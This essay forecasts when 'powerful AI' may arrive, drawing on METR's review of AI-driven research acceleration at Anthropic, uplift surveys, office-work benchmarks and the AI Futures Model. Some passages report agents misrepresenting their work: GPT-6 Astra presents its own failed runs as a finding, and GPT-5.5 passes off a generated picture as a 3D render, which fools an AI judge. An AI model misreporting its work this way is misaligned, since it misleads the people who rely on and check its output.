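At the pace of 2025, AI agents would still be well short of Greenblatt's schedule in early 2027, so the forecast depends on progress getting faster. AI could speed up progress by helping to build its successors. Uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people at a company, like the speeds for research engineers in Greenblatt's schedule. It differs from the pace of progress, which is how quickly the models improve compared with an earlier period. Because experiments also need chips, an uplift of 2x raises the pace by much less than 2x.

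### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

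METR got better access than it had expected. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models and let METR question the researchers who could explain them, but Anthropic could refuse any request. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that is easy to check.

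Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The main measurement METR could publish comes from an index called AECI.

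### One score from many benchmarks

Models soon saturate any single benchmark, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's version is called AECI.

The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has an ability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

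score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points more able gets 73%, one 20 points more able gets 88%, and one 30 points more able gets 95%. Each step is the same gain in ability, although the percentages rise less and less. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. It can therefore compare an old model with a new one that never took the same tests, as long as models in between took some of each.

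Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* treated 1.5 points on AECI as about a month of progress. METR used the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could include models that never went on sale on the same timeline as the rest. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

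### How firm is the factor of two?

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The formula also assumes a particular spread of easy and hard questions in a benchmark, which affects how much ability a rise from 90% to 95% represents. When METR tried other assumptions, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 times, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9 times. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

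The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's models improved rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which makes later progress look steeper. If the company's normal pace had been 20% faster than METR measured, the ratio would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6. But AI in general did not progress slowly during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI documented an acceleration that began in 2024, apparently when companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Most of METR's baseline falls after that, so the new acceleration comes on top of an earlier one.

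When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4, close to the bottom of the range it considered plausible. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is just a correction, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

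Anthropic's unreleased models are the best evidence that the change is lasting, because they stay on the steeper trend line after the jump at Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz traced the estimated speed-up from at least 1.5x in September's system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7x in the card for Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest grade of model, and then to 1.9x once METR added the latest internal models. These estimates share most of their data, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, they rose as new models arrived, whereas the effect of a one-off jump should have faded. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

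A more basic limitation is that benchmarks consist of tasks that can be graded. Epoch AI warned that the 2024 speed-up might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify, and METR found in its own tests in November that models were much weaker at judgement than at long software projects. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also said it was unclear how far METR's finding applies to messier work. Much of Amodei's definition concerns work that is hard to check, so even if ability at checkable tasks is growing twice as fast, progress towards a system that meets the whole definition is not necessarily twice as fast.

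### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic did not think AI caused the jump to Mythos Preview.

The 80% is a subjective estimate that METR called substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so METR may have seen such evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI, staff now tried far more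 ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR did rule out one explanation with confidence, which is that Anthropic had simply increased the compute for training its models faster than before. But a company also needs compute for the much larger number of experiments that come before a final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that METR's estimate gives AI credit for what this research compute did. Tadepalli used a formula of Greenblatt's for progress in software, which here means better ways of training a model, as opposed to more chips:

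software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and compute runs the tests. If AI doubled the effective labour and nothing else changed, progress would be 1.46 times as fast. To double the speed of progress, the company would also have to double its research compute, and it would have good reason to do so if its researchers had twice as many ideas to test. On these weights, labour would account for 55% of the doubling and compute for 45%, and METR's 80% would fall to 44%. Tadepalli also arrived at a share below half.

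It is reasonable to credit AI with the whole speed-up, because Anthropic would have found the extra chips less useful without it. But the distinction between AI labour and research compute matters for a forecast. AI labour can grow as fast as models improve, while research compute grows only as fast as a company can get chips, which it must share with paying customers. This reasoning also assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with AI's help. METR saw data on how Anthropic used its compute, but the public can't check this assumption.

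### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not just from more compute or other inputs.

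Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning of research that speeds itself up until a single year brings the equivalent of a thousand to ten billion times as much computing power. It plans to complete several precautions by the time its models reach the threshold, including logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for signs of trouble.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models up to 15 July. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic also let METR read a private version, in which it was less certain of this. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2x, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x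 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

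Soon after that, at the start of November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and specifically not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, expecting a doubling is enough. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's research has already doubled in speed, but it shows that the company with the best view of the data expects this soon. Based on METR's public report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

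Even a definite doubling would leave Anthropic far from meeting Greenblatt's test for AI R&D, which is that the models would keep improving at the same rate if the staff stopped working. The August report included a more direct measure called CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview can reliably diagnose. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

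| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| "Model 2" (unreleased, July 2026) | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for full replacement of research staff | 85% |

Mythos 5 is at least as strong as Mythos Preview on most other tests, so its lower score here suggests that a gap of a few points means little. Diagnosing a known problem is also only one part of research, since someone first has to notice the problem or decide that it is worth solving. Anthropic concluded in August that AI could not yet replace its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, but according to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of the company's engineers thought that AI might be able to replace junior employees within several months.

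### How much faster do researchers work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made people at Anthropic work much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment and saw only the public version, roughly estimated their speedup.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of each unit of compute. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods normally contribute more, the factor is smaller. Cotra thought a factor of 2.5 to 3 was reasonable, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because some of the acceleration may not come from AI.

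Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months of faster progress the necessary increase in labour would be larger still. Cotra settled on about 10x, with wide uncertainty, which is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work in one day.

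Cotra's estimate is close to the average in informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, who reported that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. But small changes to her assumptions move her estimate a great deal, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. For example, if research compute had grown as much as effective labour, as Tadepalli suggests, an uplift of 2x to 3x would be enough, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

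Other estimates of uplift are much lower. The last column of this table uses Greenblatt's formula to show how much each would speed up software progress if it applied to all research labour and research compute stayed the same.

| Estimate | Period | Uplift | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's developer study | from August 2025 | 1.04x to 1.2x | 1.02x to 1.11x |
| Anthropic staff survey | autumn 2025 | about 1.25x | 1.13x |
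| Greenblatt, for engineers | April 2026 | about 1.7x | 1.34x |
| Kwa, from code output | second quarter of 2026 | about 2.5x | 1.66x |
| Anthropic staff survey | spring 2026 | about 4x | 2.14x |
| Anthropic Slack polls | October 2026 | about 12x | 3.9x |

AI improved a lot during these months, so some of the spread between the estimates reflects real change. But Greenblatt's estimate and the staff's 4x describe the same company at about the same time and differ by more than a factor of two. The staff's figure rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months.

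#### Why self-reports run high

People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In METR's first experiment, with data from early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed that it had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI, and the tools are now much better, so they are probably right that AI speeds them up, but they could still be wrong about how much.

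They may also be answering a different question. Someone who uses AI to do a ten-hour analysis in half an hour has worked 20 times as fast on that task. But if the analysis was barely worth half an hour, and nobody would have spent ten hours on it, the company has gained very little. People may also think mainly of the part of the job where AI helps most. If half of a researcher's job is coding and AI makes coding 12 times as fast, the whole job gets only about 1.85 times as fast.

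Survey results also depend on who answers. On LessWrong, wunan shared figures from an Anthropic survey of heavy users of its models. The median uplift was 2x and the mean was above 3x, so a few very high answers pulled up the average. One commenter suspected the numbers were inflated, and another didn't believe them. People answered the Slack polls by adding an emoji, and colleagues could see the count. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

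METR (2026) had been harsher about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which the company used as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Here the errors could have made AI look less useful than it was. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way, but mostly because of other evidence.

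#### Why experiments run low

METR instead measures the speed-up by experiment, randomly deciding which of a programmer's tasks may involve AI and then comparing the times. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a repeat of this experiment that began in August 2025, with more people and newer tools. They measured a speed-up between 1.04x and 1.2x but did not trust the result.

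Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who took part tended to hold back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, since they might have had to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Nobody had a reliable way to measure how long a task takes someone supervising several agents at once. The refusals and the withheld tasks both lower the estimate, so the true speed-up was probably higher, especially for the most active users of AI. Researchers at Anthropic are much more like those users than like the programmers who stayed in the study.

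METR's more recent pilot, in which people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, avoids the main problem by giving everyone AI and varying only the model. Nobody has to give up AI, so people have less reason to refuse. But the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

#### Inferring uplift from code

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and the first author of its original paper on time horizons, tried to infer uplift from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge per day. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard formula from economics for a product that needs two ingredients. If code and all other work, such as thinking and running experiments, matter equally, then

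research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If AI doesn't help with the other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by only about 2.8, the square root of eight, because the other work can't keep up with the code.

Kwa found that the uplift is fairly close to 2.8x whether extra code is very useful or of little use without more of the other work. If extra code were of little use on its own, researchers would spend less of their time coding. Total code could then have grown eightfold only if AI made coding vastly faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If extra code were very useful, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller gain in coding speed would explain the same eightfold growth.

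The bigger assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.8 leaves a bit over four times as much code, which lowers the uplift to 2.1x. Kwa argued that wordiness can't explain most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters.

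Those later gains could still come mostly from low-value code, such as extra tests, dashboards and one-off tools. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very low value. That would leave around 2.7 times as much useful code, and an uplift of only 1.6x. Kwa's central estimate, after considering such problems, was about 2.5x. That estimate leaves out help with work other than coding, so it could also be too low.

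An uplift of 2.5x in the spring would fit METR's finding for October reasonably well. Under Greenblatt's formula, that uplift would make software progress about 1.66 times as fast, and stronger models came out over the summer. But the spring uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6x to 4x, and the only figure for October comes from emoji votes.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published a more concrete measure, the share of real research tasks that its agents complete without help. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The number of tasks completed for each one failed rose from 0.3 to 0.85, almost tripling in seven months. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may well choose harder ones as the agents improve, in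 which case the real improvement was larger.

The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". That seems a fair description of an assistant that handles routine work well but fails at about half of the tasks that take an afternoon.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, though it costs OpenAI less than that to provide. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are quick to spot and a researcher can run many agents at once. That speeds up research but doesn't come close to replacing the researcher. In Greenblatt's schedule, by contrast, AI would usually complete engineering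 tasks that take a person many months by September. OpenAI's tasks are not a random sample of engineering work, and its people know their own code, which shortens the time the tasks take them, but these differences could not plausibly explain the gap between a few hours and many months.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

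At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps build its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them alone. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster over the year. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on an index tracked over time, though it could miss a change that began in the autumn.

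Google DeepMind also has AI write most of its code but does not report a large acceleration, which makes it harder to generalize from Anthropic. Anthropic may use AI better or have better AI, or the two companies' indexes may measure different things. METR's figure of 1.4 with other developers' models included shows how much the choice of models alone can change the answer.

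## Can AI do a remote professional's job?

AI research is the work that AI companies most want to automate, and much of it is code that a computer can check. Amodei's definition also covers everything else a remote worker does, and Greenblatt took this to mean that AI could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Jobs are harder to test than single tasks because a worker also has to find out what needs doing, learn how the organisation does things, and notice when something has gone wrong.

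### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, the research group behind ECI, published *How close is AI to taking my job* in February 2026. In it, the researcher Anson Ho argued that benchmarks all run into the same bottlenecks, so he gave the best agents some of his regular tasks instead. The agents failed every one, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch ran a larger version in the autumn, giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch marked the work against a list of things it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy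 to hand the task over to AI.

By November newer models were out, and Hong (2026) reported their test results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on ECI. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

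An average of 82% is compatible with no acceptable work at all. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all of them is

0.82^20 ≈ 2%

A model would have to meet each requirement about 97% of the time to produce an acceptable report half the time. This estimate assumes that failures are independent, whereas models tend to miss the hardest requirements repeatedly. But that tendency also makes the last 18 points harder to gain than the earlier ones.

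*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples from the October round, in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, but it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one from the same request.

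Fable's score rose by 17 points in one release, assuming Epoch kept the tasks and marking the same, and the number of requirements it missed halved. OpenAI's score didn't change. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, a couple of lucky or unlucky results could explain much of Fable's gain or OpenAI's lack of one. Epoch's work also involves more research and judgement than most office jobs, so an AI that fails at it might still handle much routine administration. The models had no chance to revise their work, whereas a new employee usually gets comments on a first draft.

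### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost clients more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each.

In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each AI agent has a computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent plays a demanding client and keeps sending the work back until it is good enough or the money runs out. People then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work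 is at least as good.

When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Fable 5 still failed all three projects that the Center for AI Safety chose as illustrations. One was a new 3D design for an engagement ring, which looked much better than earlier attempts, but an evaluator found fault with the prongs.

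This is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's date. The ratio of accepted to rejected projects rose about sevenfold in eight months. If it kept rising at that rate, the automation rate would be close to 40% in December 2026 and almost 80% by July 2027. But this projection uses only two data points, and some of the rise came from better tools and the second agent rather than from better models. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than a job, because the client has already decided what to buy and collected the necessary files.

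*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of office work, covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals supply tasks based on their actual work, and experts compare an AI's version with a person's without knowing which is which. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report, so newer tests now give a better picture of the strongest models.

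In APEX-Agents, agents use ordinary office software to carry out tasks of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. In late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, just ahead of Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. Surge AI's GDP.pdf has 100 tasks that depend on careful reading of professional documents, such as checking an insurance claim for hail damage. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on GDP.pdf.

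In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to GDPval's method of choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars in a few fields where very capable models are worth their price, so they test models in 11 of these fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. The best model scored 12% at the start of November. After the next round of releases, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on the 206 tasks, although Fable 5.2 had done far better on Epoch's tasks.

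Researchers at Berkeley collected over 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations for Agents' Last Exam. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that every agent the researchers tested, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier.

| Test | Kind of work | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, corporate law, consulting | 75.5% | Sonnet 5.5 |
| GDP.pdf | Reading professional documents | 30.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
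| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 15.8% | Fable 5 |
| GDPx | Difficult work in 11 valuable fields | 12% | Best model in early November |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | Long expert tasks | 0% | Every agent tested |

The scores range from zero to three quarters mainly because the designers chose tasks of very different difficulty. None of them measures the share of office work that AI can do. The Remote Labor Index comes closest because its projects come from a real market, but that market includes a lot of design and animation and very little accounting or project management.

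OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". That may be true of a spreadsheet or a set of slides, but at Epoch, GPT-6.2 Astra missed about a third of what the employer wanted.

### More code, but not more software

Companies have used AI for programming longer than for most other office work, so programming is a good place to look for its effect on output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026, using records of 300 million events such as code changes, finished tasks and meetings. The companies adopted AI at different times, partly because some take much longer than others to approve new software, so the study could compare companies that already had AI with those that didn't yet.

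After companies adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code changes for review. But the number of tasks and projects the companies finished didn't rise by a statistically significant amount. Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that engineers had moved on to bigger tasks instead. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) drew attention to Ars Technica's report on the study in October.

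Much of the gain disappeared in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that reviews in the study took 49% longer and reviewers asked for revisions nearly twice as often. Suppose a change used to take ten hours to write and four to review. Writing code 30% faster saves 2.3 hours, but the longer review adds about two, so the net saving is only about 20 minutes. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the extra review time is likely to be waiting rather than work.

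The data end just before Mythos Preview, so they mostly describe agents weaker than today's. They also cover whole companies, including engineers who hardly used AI. The study is therefore poor evidence of what the best models can do now, but it shows why even a large gain at one step of a job can do little for the rest.

### Why high scores don't add up to a job

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents for Epoch. They expected AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rose, but argued that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Whoever writes a fair test has to say exactly what they want and supply everything needed to do it, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

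A designer at Epoch, for example, has to decide what a chart should make clear and what to leave out. Nobody writes these decisions down in full, so a new employee learns to make them from examples and corrections. Fable 5.1 had the examples but didn't grasp what they were meant to show. METR saw a similar weakness in open-ended research, where Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success.

Errors can also build up over a long job. If an agent takes 100 steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it gets all of them right only 37% of the time. In software, a failed test often exposes the mistake, so the agent can go back and fix it. GPT-6 Astra had no such warning in its experiment at Epoch, so it based a conclusion on one bad setting.

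The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project took a professional. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it can't yet transcribe music or try out a video game as it runs. On this kind of work, AI seems to be limited more by tasks it can't do at all than by how long it has to keep working. METR's time horizons are therefore weak evidence about remote work in general, and even a horizon of several months in software wouldn't imply that AI could do a month of work in another field.

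Someone also has to check the result. An employer who hands 15.8% of projects to AI doesn't save 15.8% of the cost, because nobody knows beforehand which projects AI will do acceptably. Another AI can't yet do the checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 had made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a proper render. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, which AI agents are bad at.

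### Could slow adoption hide the ability?

AI might already be able to do far more office work than companies let it do. Before a company uses a new tool, it usually has to gather information, get approval from its lawyers and security staff, and run a small trial. It may then have to reorganise the work around the tool. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on jobs, but the same would be true of almost any technology in its first months.

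Slow adoption makes unemployment and company profits poor tests of Anthropic's forecast, but it can't explain the results from Epoch or the Remote Labor Index. Those researchers gave the work directly to the models, with the necessary software and no approval process, and most of what the models produced still wasn't good enough. Epoch also adopts AI quickly when it works. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step. AI companies have even less reason to delay adoption, yet OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of the research tasks that take its staff an afternoon.

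Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He calls it jagged because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer through simple mistakes or made-up facts. His definition leaves out dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes giving people instructions and directing their experiments, and its standard is the best humans rather than most experts. A model can therefore almost meet Mollick's definition and still be some way from Amodei's.

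### Millions of fast copies

The last part of Amodei's definition depends on chips more than on intelligence. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each copy writes 50 tokens a second without a break, about 15 times as fast as a person speaks. A data centre can then run

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip / 50

One of the largest data centres uses about a gigawatt. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, the data centre can power 500,000 chips. Companies don't publish how many tokens a chip can produce with their best models. If each chip produces 500 tokens a second across all the copies it runs, the data centre could run five million copies. At 50 tokens a second, it could run 500,000. The true figure could be outside this range, since agents also use a lot of computing power for reading, but a million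 copies looks achievable with today's hardware.

Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and expected growth to slow. A company that kept up that pace for another year would go from running 500,000 copies to running 2.3 million. It would run fewer if powerful AI were a bigger model that needed more computing power per token.

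Money is a tighter limit. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the model's price as $40 per million output tokens. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 an hour, which costs $7.20, or about $63,000 for a year of running nonstop. That is roughly an office worker's salary, but the copy works more than four times as many hours. A million copies would cost $63 billion a year at this price, excluding input tokens, though Anthropic would pay less to run its own model.

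Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, also works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The speed at which a model generates text overstates how fast it works, because it writes out a lot of reasoning that a person would do silently. METR typically finds models several times faster than people at its tasks. Customers can run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price per token, which would bring some work to around the bottom of Amodei's range.

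Even at five times human speed, a million copies running day and night would do as much work as 22 million full-time employees. America has about 160 million workers. If half of them do work that could be done remotely, 22 million is enough to do a quarter of that work, the share in Greenblatt's test. AI is closer to meeting this part of the definition than any other, but the copies could replace that many employees only if they can work without supervision. Each copy would do 120 hours' worth of human work a day. If checking that work took a person 5% as long as doing it, a million copies would need about 1.1 million full-time reviewers.

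## What dates do quantitative models give?

AI cannot yet do a remote job unaided, so the forecast depends on how quickly it improves. Several researchers have built mathematical models to estimate this. The best known is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In August 2026 the group's central estimates for when coding would be automated ranged from late 2027 to early 2030. By November the group thought AI would probably be able to take over all of AI research during 2027.

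### How the AI Futures Model works

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power a company uses to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. The model uses estimates of how many researchers and chips the leading company will have in each future year to calculate how fast effective compute grows.

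It starts with coding. At each level of effective compute, AI can do a share of the coding in AI research, and people do the rest. Extra coding labour speeds up research, though the supply of chips for experiments limits the gain. This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that the leading company values so much for coding that it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

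The next stage is research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The model uses an estimate that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as a typical researcher's. AI's taste also improves with effective compute, and AI eventually becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), meaning that a company would choose it alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

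Automation then speeds up research, which produces better methods. These raise effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and judgement and so speeds up research again. The loop is weaker because each improvement is harder to find than the last and the supply of chips is limited. If the loop is still strong enough, progress keeps accelerating and soon reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Running the model many times with different values for its 33 parameters gives a range of dates.

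Powerful AI is not one of these milestones, but it should arrive after a SAR and a little before TED-AI, since Greenblatt's analysis for Redwood Research put it between the equivalent milestones in *AI 2027*. An AC doesn't need human engineers but may still need people to direct the research. A SAR would pass Greenblatt's test for AI R&D but might not be useful to a drug company. TED-AI covers virtually all tasks, which is slightly more than the "most relevant fields" in Amodei's definition.

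### Extrapolating uplift

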